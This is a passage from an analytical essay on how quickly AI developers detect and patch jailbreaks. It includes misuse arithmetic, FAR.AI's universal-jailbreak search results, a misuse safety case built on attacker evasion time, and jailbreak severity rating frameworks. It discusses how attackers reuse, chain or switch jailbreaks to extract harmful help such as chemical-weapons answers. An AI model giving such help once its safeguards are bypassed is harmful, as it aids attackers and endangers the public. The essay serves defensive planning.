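The same formulas show which improvements would help most in this case.

| Change | Before the fix | Next 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 77 | 237 |
| Detection takes one day instead of three | 80 | 77 | 157 |
| The update takes two hours instead of a day | 123 | 77 | 200 |
| The fix removes 99.6% of successes | 160 | 5 | 165 |
| Detection takes 14 days | 600 | 77 | 677 |

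Detecting the jailbreak two days earlier helps slightly more than a nearly perfect fix. Over longer periods, the quality of the fix matters more, because after about 62 days more attacks have succeeded despite the original fix than before it was deployed.

Developers also have to decide how long to test an update. An extra day of testing allows λ more successful attacks, but if it lowers s by Δs, it prevents λ · Δs · H later. If H is 30 days, the extra day prevents more attacks than it allows when it lowers s by more than 1/30, or about 3.3 percentage points. This calculation leaves out legitimate users, who also benefit when testing reveals that an update blocks harmless messages.

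Sangfor's update times leave out detection, which may take up most of the window. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. If they are right, better reporting channels could save more time than faster training.

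Deployment can also happen in stages. If 30% of the successes in the example came through a cloud platform that received the update two days late, attackers would succeed about 24 more times.

The daily rate of misuse is unlikely to stay constant. If a jailbreak spreads on a public forum and the number of successful uses doubles each day, starting at 10, there are 150 in the first four days and 160 on the fifth. While the doubling continues, each extra day of delay allows more misuse than all the earlier days combined.

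A private jailbreak may be used rarely and go undetected for a long time. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of detecting each successful use, it needs 100 such uses on average to find the jailbreak. That takes two and a half days at 40 successful uses a day, but more than three months at one a day. A developer's record of quick detection may therefore reflect how heavily attackers used the jailbreaks it found, and reveal little about the ones it missed.

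### One answer or weeks of access

These totals count every success equally, but some harms require only one. For example, a single working exploit could be enough to break into an unpatched server. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies contrasts a single toxic answer with the harmful processes that universal jailbreaks make possible, which take many interactions.

Consider a person who needs 25 successful exchanges a day for 20 days, or 500 in all. If the person starts as soon as the jailbreak works and the fix takes effect after four days, they have 100 of the 500. In general, for a project that needs L days of steady access,

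share obtained before the fix = W / L, up to a maximum of 1.

If the same effort then produces only 6.4% as many successes, the person gets 1.6 a day, and the remaining 400 would take 250 days. To keep to the original schedule, the person would need almost 16 times as many attempts, each of which gives the developer another chance to notice. The developer may also be able to use stored logs to find the account behind the first 100 exchanges.

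Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that in November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for requests about chemical weapons. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to get one answer and nearly 36,000 to get 500. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak could get 500 answers in far fewer attempts by reusing it until an update blocks it. Rapid response is most useful against this reuse.

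The reasoning fails if the early answers are the most valuable. The first 100 exchanges might cover the whole plan of a project, while the other 400 deal with minor problems. Blocking 80% of the exchanges would then prevent much less than 80% of the help.

It also assumes that something outside the conversation slows the attacker down. Someone growing cells in a laboratory, for example, has to wait for each result before asking what went wrong. But an attacker who can write all 500 questions in advance could send one a minute and finish in just over eight hours. Software attacks can be even faster if the model uses tools to do the work itself.

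An attacker may have another jailbreak ready when one is fixed. If each lasts four days before a fix, five are enough for a 20-day project, as long as no fix also blocks the next jailbreak. In July 2026, the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI tested how hard it is to find such replacements. It combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance, and ran them against four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons.

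*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that tests found 448 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. The attacks drew on the same techniques, so many of the 448 Grok jailbreaks may belong to a few families, and one good update could block many of them. FAR.AI did not test how many would survive an update.

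The same attacks produced no universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after more than $14,200 of searching on each. Some may still exist, since government testers had found universal jailbreaks of Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before its launch. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can switch to another. A fast response by one developer may therefore only move the misuse to other models, unless the attacker needs an ability that those models lack.

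### Estimating risk from the effort of evasion

To judge whether a response is fast enough, a developer also needs to estimate how often successful jailbreaks lead to real harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

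The developer first measures how much work the safeguards create for attackers. Experts write harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project, and a red team tries to get them answered. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

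An "uplift model" then turns evasion time into risk. The expected damage per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

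Safeguards lower this risk by making each attempt take longer. If a person makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the person also spends E(r) days on evasion, so

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The person has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 10% chance of success after 60 answered requests and no chance before that. At three requests a day, they would need 20 days with an unprotected assistant. If half of them are willing to spend that long, about five succeed each year. Now suppose evading the safeguards adds 40 days, and only 10 of the 100 would continue for the full 60 days. About one would then succeed each year. If 0.4 a year would have succeeded with no assistant, the safeguards have cut the added risk from 4.6 successful attacks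 a year to 0.6, entirely because more people give up.

After release, the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets. If the model predicts that risk will exceed a chosen threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and recommend practising the response before release.

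One simulation tests whether responding within a month is fast enough. Attempts to cause harm begin at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. People who have already started keep their progress and from then on advance as quickly as they would with an unprotected assistant. Risk rises gradually because most projects still need time to finish. In the published example, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a response within one month would have been fast enough.

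### Where the estimate could be wrong

The three-month result depends on invented settings. If dangerous projects took days instead of months, the risk would pass the threshold much sooner. The method may also contain an error, because the published pseudocode seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the simulation did the same, it would overstate the risk, and the three-month estimate would be too short, which errs on the side of caution.

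It is also unclear when the month begins. In the main argument, it starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote includes the time needed to notice that risk. If the month starts at identification, the example leaves up to two months for detection. A developer that took three months to discover the jailbreak would reach the threshold before starting work on a fix.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. It is difficult to choose a cautious value for the number of attempts, a. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to cause harm or when they start, but a widely reported jailbreak could plausibly attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Risk would rise in proportion to the number of attempts.

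The uplift model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant, and gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests per day. Real attackers could concentrate on whatever the guard misses, or collect answers while a jailbreak still works. The assumption is more reasonable for troubleshooting, because people can't ask about a failed experiment before it fails.

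The daily limit strongly affects how well patching appears to work. In the hypothetical deployment, the developer updates its models every 24 hours. During testing, it also updates them whenever a tester has obtained three answers, because it assumes a novice can't benefit from more than three a day. Someone who could use 25 answers a day would get 25 before the daily update, but the test would allow only three. If updates took ten days, towards the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for ordinary fixes, even someone who could use only three a day would get 30.

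The risk estimate also depends on the red team being at least as capable as the novices. Clymer and colleagues would pay testers for successful evasion and exclude anyone with shares in the company, who might profit from a launch. But far more people will attack a deployed model than any company can hire, and one of them may find a jailbreak that makes evasion easy for everyone. Continued testing can account for this if the jailbreak is public or for sale, but not if a small group keeps it private. The case also covers only novices, so the developer must show separately that the assistant does not add too much risk by helping experts or well-funded groups.

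Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also leave unsolved the important case where harm takes only a few requests or happens too quickly for an update to help. A developer facing such a threat has to rely on safeguards that work the first time, restricted access, or measures outside the model, such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers reach it.

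### Using severity to decide what to fix first

A developer with several open jailbreaks and a small staff has to decide which to fix first. Ranking them by number of successes would put a jailbreak that produces 1,000 insults a day ahead of one that produces two advanced exploits. Severity ratings are meant to correct this by accounting for what each success gives the attacker.

In July 2026, after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks of cyber safeguards. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the scale as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Later that year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. According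 to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, the two are strikingly similar.

| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains beyond existing tools | Capability gain, up to 4 | Capability gain, 0 to 3 |
| How many kinds of attack it helps with | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope, 0 to 3 |
| How little work or skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3 |
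| How easily an attacker can obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3 |
| Final rating | Five levels, from none to critical | From low to critical |

The Forum groups its scores into severity and likelihood. A jailbreak with the highest scores lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards, works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, needs little effort even from a novice, and is easy for anyone to look up. A jailbreak with the lowest scores works on one target, needs an expert to guide it, and takes a lot of money or special access to find.

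Both frameworks give priority to capability gain. Under Anthropic's draft, a capability-gain score of zero ends the assessment, and the jailbreak is rated "informational" however easy it is to use. Tom's Hardware reports that in the Forum's framework, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic, for example, may add nothing to what the attacker could already buy on the black market. A zero means that developers should deal with the jailbreak through their usual policies and security ratings, not that the Forum considers it harmless.

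Because the rating compares a model with existing tools, it can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects it, so the gain is zero. Developers therefore need to re-rate open jailbreaks as other tools improve.

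This baseline can include other companies' poorly protected models. If attackers can easily jailbreak one capable model, jailbreaking a second model with the same abilities adds little harm and may receive a low score. That is a sensible way for a single developer to measure added harm. But if every developer used it to postpone repairs, attackers would still have several vulnerable models to choose from.

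Adding the scores makes more sense than it may seem. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, much as each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies a quantity. In the simple model above,

harm per day = successes per day × harm per success,

so log(harm per day) = log(successes per day) + log(harm per success).

Ease of use and discovery affect the number of successes, while capability gain and breadth affect the harm from each. The sum of the four scores is only a rough guide because nobody has shown that one point has the same effect on every measure. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on the other measures totals 10, while one that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 on the others totals 6. Plain addition would rank the first higher despite its small capability gain, though the Forum's priority for capability gain would limit this effect.

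Anthropic treats the level it calculates for a jailbreak as a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other open jailbreaks, or if no fix is likely soon. The level can also rise if a confidential report leaks, because the discoverability score is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret and rises to its maximum once the technique is public.

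A team that fixes jailbreaks one at a time should start with the one that causes the most daily harm for each day of repair work, which isn't always the most severe. Suppose jailbreak A causes 10 units of harm a day and takes five days to fix, while B causes six units a day and takes one day. Fixing A first allows 10 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 86 units of harm, while fixing B first allows 6 × 1 + 10 × 6 = 66. The exception is when the team can quickly limit A by other means, such as a temporary filter or restricted access.

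Neither framework sets a deadline for each level, and both cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither can be used to rank a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.
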